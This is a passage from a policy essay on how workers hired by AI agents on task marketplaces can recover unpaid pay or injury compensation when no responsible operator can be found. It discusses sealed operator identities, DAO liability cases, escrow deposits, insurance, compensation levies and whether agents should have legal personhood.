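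This is close to what a worker needs, but the law protects buyers of goods and services, and she is selling a service. The rule could even work against her. If she runs errands as a business and a private individual hires her, she may be the trader, and the platform would have to show her name and address to the person whose agent hired her.

The rule also exempts platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, which would almost certainly include a marketplace run by three people. Platforms must also delete the information six months after their contract with the trader ends, which is too soon for many injury claims.

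A matching rule for requesters would require the marketplace to collect and check the same details before anyone could post a paid task, and to show the worker those of any business that hired her. It would apply to both humans and agents, so nobody would have to prove which had written the listing. Its exemption for small companies should be narrower, because the marketplaces where agents hire people are mostly small. Checking a company number in a public register takes a few minutes, and identity-checking firms charge perhaps a dollar or two per person. That fee would be noticeable for a requester who posts one $5 errand but trivial for one who posts 20.

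### The operator's privacy

An individual may have more reason than a company to object to being named on a job posting. For example, a woman who has left a violent partner might use an agent to hire someone to collect her belongings from his house. If the posting showed her new address, he could find it by browsing the site. Anyone who posts tasks from home has a milder version of the same worry, and a public list of operators would also help fraudsters. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that leaked records of what agents do could show attackers which users are worth targeting.

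The name of the party behind an agent doesn't have to be visible to everyone. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues note that in a payment, for example, the bank could see an agent's identifier while the other party could not, or the reverse. They also suggest that in some cases only government authorities might see a user's identity. That would suit a criminal investigation but wouldn't help a worker with an unpaid bill.

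A better compromise for the worker is a *sealed identity*. The marketplace checks who the operator is, hides his name from the public and gives it to a worker who has a valid claim. How well this works depends mostly on what counts as valid. If the worker needs a court order, sealing changes little, because legal fees would again take most of her claim. If she only has to ask, a stalker could accept a $5 errand to learn who posted it.

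A simple rule could cover unpaid work. The worker shows that the requester accepted her, that she sent the work and that the payment is overdue. The marketplace then tells the operator, who has ten days to pay her or to place the disputed amount in escrow while a neutral person decides. If he does neither, she gets his name and address. Operators who pay their bills, including the woman hiding from her partner, could then keep their addresses secret.

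An injury claim is harder because the sum is unknown and the operator may think he did nothing wrong. If his insurer agrees to handle the claim, the worker may not need his name. Otherwise, medical records and proof that she was on the task should be enough to unseal the name, unless the operator can show that disclosure would endanger him. In that case, the marketplace could accept legal papers on his behalf.

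When a requester's name is sealed, honest workers learn it only if something goes wrong, so they can't consider it when deciding whether to take the job. The posting should therefore include a notice that the name is sealed, and a requester who demands a worker's identity document shouldn't be able to hide his own name from her. The second rule alone would affect many of RentAHuman's requesters.

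Somebody also has to keep the names safe for years. Chan and colleagues point out that hackers could steal a database linking IDs to users and that governments could misuse it. A young marketplace may go out of business before a three-year deadline for an injury claim expires. The payment company might be better placed to keep the names, since it usually has to identify its customers anyway. Whoever keeps the names must first verify them, because a record containing only an email address is useless to the worker.

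### A notice for the warehouse job

If Quillmoor had to put a notice on the invented warehouse tasks, it could look like this. Every name and detail is invented.

> An AI agent posted this task for Quillmoor Valuations LLC, a company registered in New York, United States. Quillmoor is hiring you for itself, not for a client. The marketplace has checked the company's registration. Quillmoor's address for legal papers is 18 Example Street, Albany, New York. If something goes wrong, you can call Dana Ruiz, our operations manager, on 555-0142, but in an emergency your first call should be to 911. Ms Ruiz is a human who can approve your work, release your pay or stop the task, and she answers within two working days. Your pay is $90. The marketplace is holding it now and will send it to you two days after the deadline unless Ms Ruiz gives you a written reason for rejecting the photographs. We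 have accident insurance for people doing this task, with Example Mutual, policy 00417. We need the photographs to value equipment that a bank has accepted as security for a loan, and the warehouse manager has agreed to your visit. We also post tasks under another display name, and all our tasks carry this notice. The marketplace will keep the listing, messages, photographs and payment records for six years, and you can ask for a free copy.

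Besides the seven items, this notice includes the purpose of the photographs and the warehouse manager's permission, because the task requires a stranger to enter a private building. A notice for holding a sign in a public square could leave both out and fit the rest into five or six lines.

With this notice on all ten tasks, the woman would know that the same company was behind both display names and that her $900 of work passed the $800 threshold. She could call Ms Ruiz about the four missing payments and, from the hospital, tell the insurer about her ankle.

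If the operator were a private individual with a sealed identity, the opening would instead read: "An AI agent posted this task for a private individual in New York State. The marketplace has checked this person's identity document. It will give you their name and address if you do the work and they neither pay you nor put the money in escrow within ten days of your complaint. It will also do so if you are injured and no insurer takes up your claim."

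## What can be done when no responsible party is found

None of the ten listings in the invented case carried a notice like Quillmoor's. Suppose the woman has written to the marketplace, followed up the payment references and spoken to a lawyer, and still has nobody to sue for her $360. Her options now depend on why there is nobody. The operator may be hiding, or his company may have closed or run out of money. A thief may have posted the tasks from somebody else's account. Or the operator may have died or lost interest and left the agent running.

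### What is left to claim against

An anonymous operator may well have money, so it can be worth keeping the claim alive in case he is identified. In the meantime, the worker's best hope is any money the marketplace holds in escrow, and after that a claim that the marketplace broke its own terms. The payment company probably owes her nothing for the task, though it may know who the operator is.

A worker can't keep a case against "John Doe" open forever. In New York's courts, suing under that name protects her from a missed deadline only if she made real efforts to identify the defendant in time. Federal judges may also dismiss claims against defendants who remain unnamed. In a lawsuit over the crypto site Pump Fun that began in January 2025, the judge gave the plaintiffs' lawyers until 10 September to explain why she shouldn't dismiss the claims against 25 unnamed promoters, according to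 Protos' *Solana Labs dropped from Burwick Law's Pump Fun lawsuit*.

If a company has dissolved or emptied its bank account, the worker should look for its insurer. In New York, someone who wins an injury judgment against a company can generally sue its liability insurer if the judgment is still unpaid after 30 days. In Britain, she can often claim directly from the insurer, even if the company no longer exists. But liability insurance doesn't cover unpaid bills. To recover the $360 she is owed, she would have to pursue whoever took the money out of the company, which would cost far more than that.

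Employees have some options that genuine contractors don't. New York makes the ten largest owners of a private company personally liable for its employees' unpaid wages, and EU countries must have a scheme that covers some wages when an employer becomes insolvent.

If the account that hired her was stolen, the name she finally gets may belong to another victim. He will say he never authorised the tasks, and he will probably be right unless he used the photographs. If the thief also used a stolen card, the cardholder's bank can take the money back from the marketplace, which may then try to take it back from her. American law generally lets people keep money they accepted in good faith for work they did. But a marketplace that can deduct the money from her balance doesn't need to go to court, so she should withdraw her earnings promptly. For the four unpaid tasks, the best party to pursue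 is the marketplace, which decided how carefully to check who was logging in. If the police catch the thief, a criminal court can order him to compensate her.

An operator who has lost interest still owes the worker the money. If he has died, his estate owes what he owed, and any money of his in the agent's wallet belongs to the estate. It is harder to say whether the estate owes payment for tasks the agent posted after his death. A principal's death ends a human agent's authority, but under the Restatement, only once the agent learns of it. It is unclear how a court would apply that rule to software, which might never receive any notice of the death. The worker should write to the executor quickly, because an executor in New York who has heard of no claim can generally distribute the estate after seven months without being personally liable for doing so.

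Leibo and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and runs for years after its owner's death. Even then, the marketplace can close the agent's account and the server company can switch it off. Neither step pays the worker, but the money the agent uses to pay for its servers must be held somewhere.

She may also be able to get help for her ankle from public schemes that don't depend on finding the operator. Medicaid may cover her treatment if her income is low enough. New York compensates people injured in crimes even if the police never identify the offender, but that wouldn't cover an accidental fall in a warehouse.

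### The people behind Ooki DAO and Lido DAO

Some crypto projects that call themselves *decentralized autonomous organizations*, or DAOs, have argued in court that there is nobody to sue because they are only software. People who hold a DAO's tokens vote on what to do with its program and money, usually without forming a company.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, sued Ooki DAO in 2022 for running an illegal trading platform. The DAO had no office where legal papers could be delivered, so the court accepted a post on its discussion forum instead (Matsumura and Hopkins, *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*). Nobody came to court to defend it. In June 2023, a judge held that Ooki DAO was a "person" under commodities law and entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542 (CFTC, 2023). The judge also ordered web hosts and domain registrars to take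 down its site. The CFTC had already found the founders liable, as members, for the DAO's debts arising from the violations.

It isn't clear whether anyone paid the penalty, but the order to the web hosts seems to have worked. In the July 2024 proposal *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, people connected with Lido DAO, another project, warned its token holders that Ooki's web infrastructure had gone down because of the order.

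Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency and earns fees by using it to help run the Ethereum network. In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), an investor who had lost money on about 132 Lido tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms. One of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus and another in the Cocos Islands, and nobody seemed to know where the third was. The court again allowed service through public posts. Token holders then voted to spend up to 200,000 DAI, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, on a Delaware company that would ask the court to dismiss the case.

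That company argued that Lido was autonomous software. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed because, according to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Under California law, two or more people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they don't intend to, and partners are personally liable for its debts. The judge kept three of the four investment firms in the case because the complaint described them as running Lido actively or intending to. He dismissed the fourth because the complaint did not describe it that way.

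An earlier case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, is closer to an injured worker's because it was about negligence. Users had lost $1.7 million in a phishing attack, and the court thought it plausible that every token holder was a partner. Similarly, if three friends run an agent together and share what it earns, each might owe the worker her full $360, so she would have to find only one of them. The theory doesn't help against an operator who works alone.

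The theory is also less settled than these cases suggest. The Ooki ruling was a default judgment, and the Lido and bZx rulings came before anyone had proved the facts. Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued*, an undated analysis, noted that no court had yet decided on the merits that a DAO can be sued. Goldman points out in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that if a vote makes someone a partner, it is hard to see why small token holders would escape liability. The Lido case was still going in January 2025, when a law firm asked to help lead it, according to Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*. No final judgment seems to have followed.

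Plaintiffs can also lose when they try to sue a project as an entity. Protos' *Burwick Law loses LIBRA lawsuit against Hayden Davis* describes a case over two crypto tokens. The defendants argued, among other things, that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that a project called Meteora was an entity anyone could sue. The judge granted the defendants' motions and didn't let the plaintiffs amend the complaint again.

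### Making the marketplace liable by default

A worker shouldn't need a theory about partnerships to collect $360. A law could give the marketplace, say, 30 days to name a responsible party she can reach. If it didn't, it would owe her the money itself and could try to recover it from the requester.

The EU has had a similar rule for defective products since 1985. If nobody can identify the manufacturer, a shop that supplied the product counts as the manufacturer unless it names the real one, or its own supplier, within a reasonable time. The new product liability directive sets a deadline of one month and extends the rule to some online platforms. Similarly, New York makes the main contractor on a construction project liable if a subcontractor doesn't pay its workers.

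The best objection is that the marketplace would pay for someone else's wrongdoing. American courts usually refuse to impose that kind of liability without a statute. In March 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the last claims against Uniswap, a crypto exchange on which investors had bought fraudulent tokens. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Exchange Uniswap Prevails In High-Profile Rug Pull Lawsuit* (2026), she compared Uniswap to a bank that unknowingly processes a money launderer's transactions.

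A task marketplace with escrow has more control than the comparison with Uniswap suggests. It decides who may post, takes a share of the pay and can hold the money until the work is done. It could also avoid the liability altogether by learning its customers' names, whereas investors in tokens traded on Uniswap could not identify the issuers.

Many of these marketplaces are tiny. A three-person company might go bankrupt after one serious injury, leaving the worker with another company that has no money to pay a claim. Default liability therefore suits claims for unpaid work better than injury claims, because the marketplace knows the price of each task and can require the requester to deposit it, but can't know in advance what an injury will cost.

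### A deposit or insurance before an agent may hire

Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" for AI agents, meaning registered capital or insurance to cover harm the agents may cause. The term comes from Roman law, under which a slave owner could give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability for that business was limited to the value of the fund.

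On a marketplace, the operator could deposit enough to cover all of his agent's open tasks. In the invented case, a deposit of $360 would have paid the woman in full without anyone learning the operator's name. The marketplace would have to hold the deposit until her review was finished or she had missed the deadline to request one. Otherwise, the agent could reject her photographs and withdraw the money on the same day.

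A deposit to cover pay need not be larger than what the operator has promised to workers, and someone who can't set aside $25 can't afford a $25 errand. So the objection that deposits would shut out people with little money isn't very convincing when the deposit covers only pay.

Worse, the Roman model capped what the owner owed. Workers need the deposit to be a minimum. If the agent runs up debts of $900 against a deposit of $360, the operator should still owe the other $540 once somebody finds him.

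A deposit large enough to cover a serious injury would be far too large for a small errand, so injuries need insurance. California's Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020, already requires something similar. Companies such as Uber must buy accident insurance for drivers who are contractors, covering at least $1 million of a driver's medical costs and lost income. An injured driver doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or know who the passenger was.

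A task marketplace could likewise buy one policy for all its workers and add the premium to the price of each task. To set the premium, an insurer could start with its records for couriers and property inspectors, whose work is much the same, and adjust it after a year or two of claims. Without those records, it might have to charge a lot at first or leave out many tasks, because it may have no record of how often people get hurt on errands for AI agents, and the errands range from holding a sign to walking around a warehouse. If no insurer would cover a task at a reasonable price, the marketplace probably shouldn't list it.

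### Funds for people who cannot find who harmed them

Some operators would still hire without insurance. California's Uninsured Employers Benefits Trust Fund can pay the usual workers' compensation benefits to injured employees of uninsured employers. The state finances the fund with charges on employers and money it recovers from those who failed to insure. But a claimant must give the employer's exact legal name, so the fund helps only workers whose employer is known but uninsured or unable to pay.

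Hit-and-run schemes are a better model, because they pay people who will never know who hurt them. In Britain, motor insurers pay a levy to the Motor Insurers' Bureau and pass the cost on in premiums. The bureau pays victims of untraced drivers roughly what a court would have awarded.

New York has its own version, the Motor Vehicle Accident Indemnification Corporation, which also charges insurers. It pays an injured person up to $25,000 in damages, on top of basic medical and wage benefits, but does not cover vehicle damage. A hit-and-run victim must normally report the accident to the police within 24 hours, notify the fund within 90 days and show that the vehicle touched them or their car. Without such conditions, someone hurt in a fall could falsely claim that an unidentified driver had hit them.

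A fund for workers hired by agents would create the same temptation. A man could have his agent hire his cousin for a $500 errand, refuse to pay, and split the fund's money with the cousin. The fund could guard against this, as the physical contact rule does for cars, by paying only if the marketplace's records showed that the requester had accepted the worker, that she had sent the work, and that nobody had paid her. It could also cap what it pays out on any one requester account, and investigate any two accounts that repeatedly defaulted on each other.

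Honest operators would complain, fairly, that they were paying for dishonest ones, just as careful drivers complain about paying for careless ones. The fund could partly address this by charging more to marketplaces where more workers go unpaid, which would also give those marketplaces a reason to check their requesters.

### What a levy might cost

The figures here are illustrative because nobody has published data on how often agents leave workers unpaid. Suppose requesters promise workers $1,000,000 in a month and 5% of it goes unpaid. The fund pays those workers the missing $50,000, then recovers 40% of that, or $20,000, from the operators it can trace. The levy has to cover the remaining $30,000, which is 3% of all promised pay, plus the cost of running the fund. On a $90 task, the levy would be $2.70 before running costs.

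As a formula:

levy = share unpaid × (1 − share recovered) + administration

The table leaves out administration.

| Share of pay that goes unpaid | Fund recovers 10% | Fund recovers 40% | Fund recovers 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

The levy is proportional to the share unpaid. Recoveries affect it less unless they are large. At 5% unpaid, recovering another tenth of the payouts lowers the levy by only half a percentage point. A fund that couldn't identify any operators would need to charge the full 5%.

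Administering the fund could cost as much as the payouts. If each unpaid task leads to one claim, and each claim takes $15 of staff time to handle, this adds about 0.8 percentage points to the levy when tasks pay $90. When they pay $25, the median in the February sample of RentAHuman postings, it adds 3 points, doubling the levy to 6%. A fund for small errands would therefore have to check most claims automatically and have staff review only the disputed ones.

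The fund could also make operators worry less about leaving workers unpaid. If defaults then rose to 8% and recoveries fell to 25%, the levy would double to 6% before administrative costs. A smaller problem is that if a marketplace charged only payments that went through, the levy would apply to $950,000 instead of $1,000,000, so the rate would have to be nearly 3.2%. Charging the levy when the task is posted avoids this.

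Injuries would need a separate calculation, because their cost depends on the number of tasks, not the pay. If one task in 20,000 led to an injury costing $30,000, the cost would be $1.50 per task, which is 1.7% of the pay for a $90 task but 6% for a $25 one. A sensible fund would cover only pay at first and leave injuries to insurance until someone has counted the accidents.

### Seizing what the agent holds

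Leibo and colleagues also look to maritime law, which has long had to deal with owners who are far away or hidden behind shell companies. A creditor can ask a court to arrest the ship itself when it is in port. The owner can get it back by putting up security. If nobody does, the court can sell the ship and pay the creditors from the proceeds. Unpaid crew are among the first creditors paid, so sailors can collect their wages without finding the owner.

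A sailor who is owed wages has a claim on the ship itself. An agent's closest equivalent to a ship is its money, such as a balance at the marketplace, a crypto wallet or prepaid credit with a cloud company. A court can reach these funds without treating the agent as a person. American prosecutors already sue property directly, as in the 2020 case *United States v. 280 Virtual Currency Accounts*. Private creditors generally have narrower powers, so a worker would probably need a new law giving her a claim on the agent's funds.

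The main objection to sanctioning an agent is that it could start a clone with fresh credentials, much as a dishonest director closes one company and opens another to escape its debts. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest requiring agents to register before doing business, so that a court could seize the registration, and putting any new agents from the same operator on probation. A clone would then start with no right to trade. This would work only where the services the agent needs refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

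In the lawsuit that Protos describes, the plaintiffs failed to stop someone from anonymising funds linked to the LIBRA token because the judge found that they hadn't shown irreparable harm. A worker would also have to act fast, since an agent could empty a wallet in seconds, long before a court read her papers. Even if she were quick enough, the wallet might hold very little.

Seizure is most useful when the marketplace holds the money. The marketplace could freeze the balance as soon as the worker complained, and a court would have to get involved only if somebody objected.

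### Should the agent become a legal person?

Leibo and colleagues would consider giving a limited kind of legal personality to agents whose owners nobody can find. Such an agent could be sued and pay damages without gaining the right to vote or other human rights. They see personality as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can combine differently for each purpose.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, for, and by the people*, agree that the law could make AI systems legal persons but argue that it shouldn't. They wrote while the European Parliament was considering "electronic persons", and they saw two dangers. People could use an artificial person to avoid the consequences of their own conduct. The artificial person might also do harm that nobody could effectively hold it to account for, especially if it owned nothing.

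Governments set up the International Tin Council, which had its own legal personality, to keep the price of tin stable. It borrowed heavily and ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member governments, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the governments were not liable for the council's debts, even though they had controlled it and could well afford to pay. If an AI agent were a separate legal person, its operator could make the same argument to a worker, with much less money at stake.

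Leibo and colleagues could answer that they mean ownerless agents, and that a worker with no one else to sue loses nothing by being able to sue the agent. But if an operator escapes the debt once nobody can find him, he has a good reason to disappear. The law would have to keep the operator liable even when the agent is liable too. Even then, the worker could collect only what the agent held, and a right to seize that money would give her the same amount without making anyone decide whether software is a person.

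The case for legal personality is stronger if the aim is to change how agents behave. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the threat of losing them gives it a reason to avoid causing harm. That may one day protect future workers, but it doesn't settle a debt already owed to a worker.

### Companies with no members

Existing company law might let an agent control a company that can own property, make contracts and sue. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described how. A person forms a limited liability company and signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a particular program decides. The person, who is the company's only member, then resigns. The company still exists, and the program in effect controls it.

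Whether this works is disputed. Under a uniform act adopted by a number of states, such a company dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern argues that the founder can write the agreement to avoid that rule. Two companies could also own each other, so that each always has a member. A court might well decide that legislators never intended such arrangements and look for the human behind them.

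Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thinks the method would work and finds that alarming. He expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because punishment doesn't deter them as it deters people. A program could also use a company's name to hide that it is a program while it trades and hires people for work offline. He doubts that any one government could stop this, since companies can easily move to a state or country with looser rules.

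If a company had no owners or managers, a worker could still sue it by name, as with Dan-Cohen's Personless Corporation. But New York's rule about the ten largest owners would not apply to anyone, and a court would have no manager to question about the company's assets. Nobody would add money once the account was empty. A law that allowed such companies should at least require them to keep enough money or insurance to cover the work they order, and to have a human representative who can approve a payment.

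### Refusing to list the task

A marketplace could prevent most of these cases by refusing any paid task that lacks a verified responsible party, whether that party's name is visible to workers or sealed. A company with no members would not count as a responsible party unless it had money or insurance behind it.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that requiring a human or corporate sponsor for every agent will be enough. A sponsor may deny having controlled or foreseen what the agent did, hide behind anonymous companies, or die. The researchers expect agents without an identifiable sponsor to be common.

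A marketplace can keep checking on a sponsor instead of relying on a single sign-up. It could make the sponsor accept liability for everything posted through the account, and ask him to log in and confirm this every month. If he died or lost interest, the agent could post for a few more weeks at most, and the deposit would cover the workers it had already hired. A thief with a stolen password could still pass this check, so the marketplace would need a second one, such as a code sent to the sponsor's phone, when an account suddenly tried to post ten warehouse jobs.

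The hardest objection to answer is that some operators would move to a marketplace with no such rule, or to a Telegram group with no escrow, and workers who need the money would follow them. No one knows how many operators would leave. If Liteplo is right that most listings on RentAHuman come from humans who run or use agents, most requesters could give a name without much trouble. A marketplace could also apply the rule first to tasks where anonymity does the most damage, such as those that require entering a private building or sharing a copy of a passport, and rely on the deposit for small errands in public places.

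The rule would have a downside for the woman in the invented case too. If her operator had refused to give his name, she would not have injured her ankle or done four tasks without pay, but she would also not have earned the $540 he paid her.
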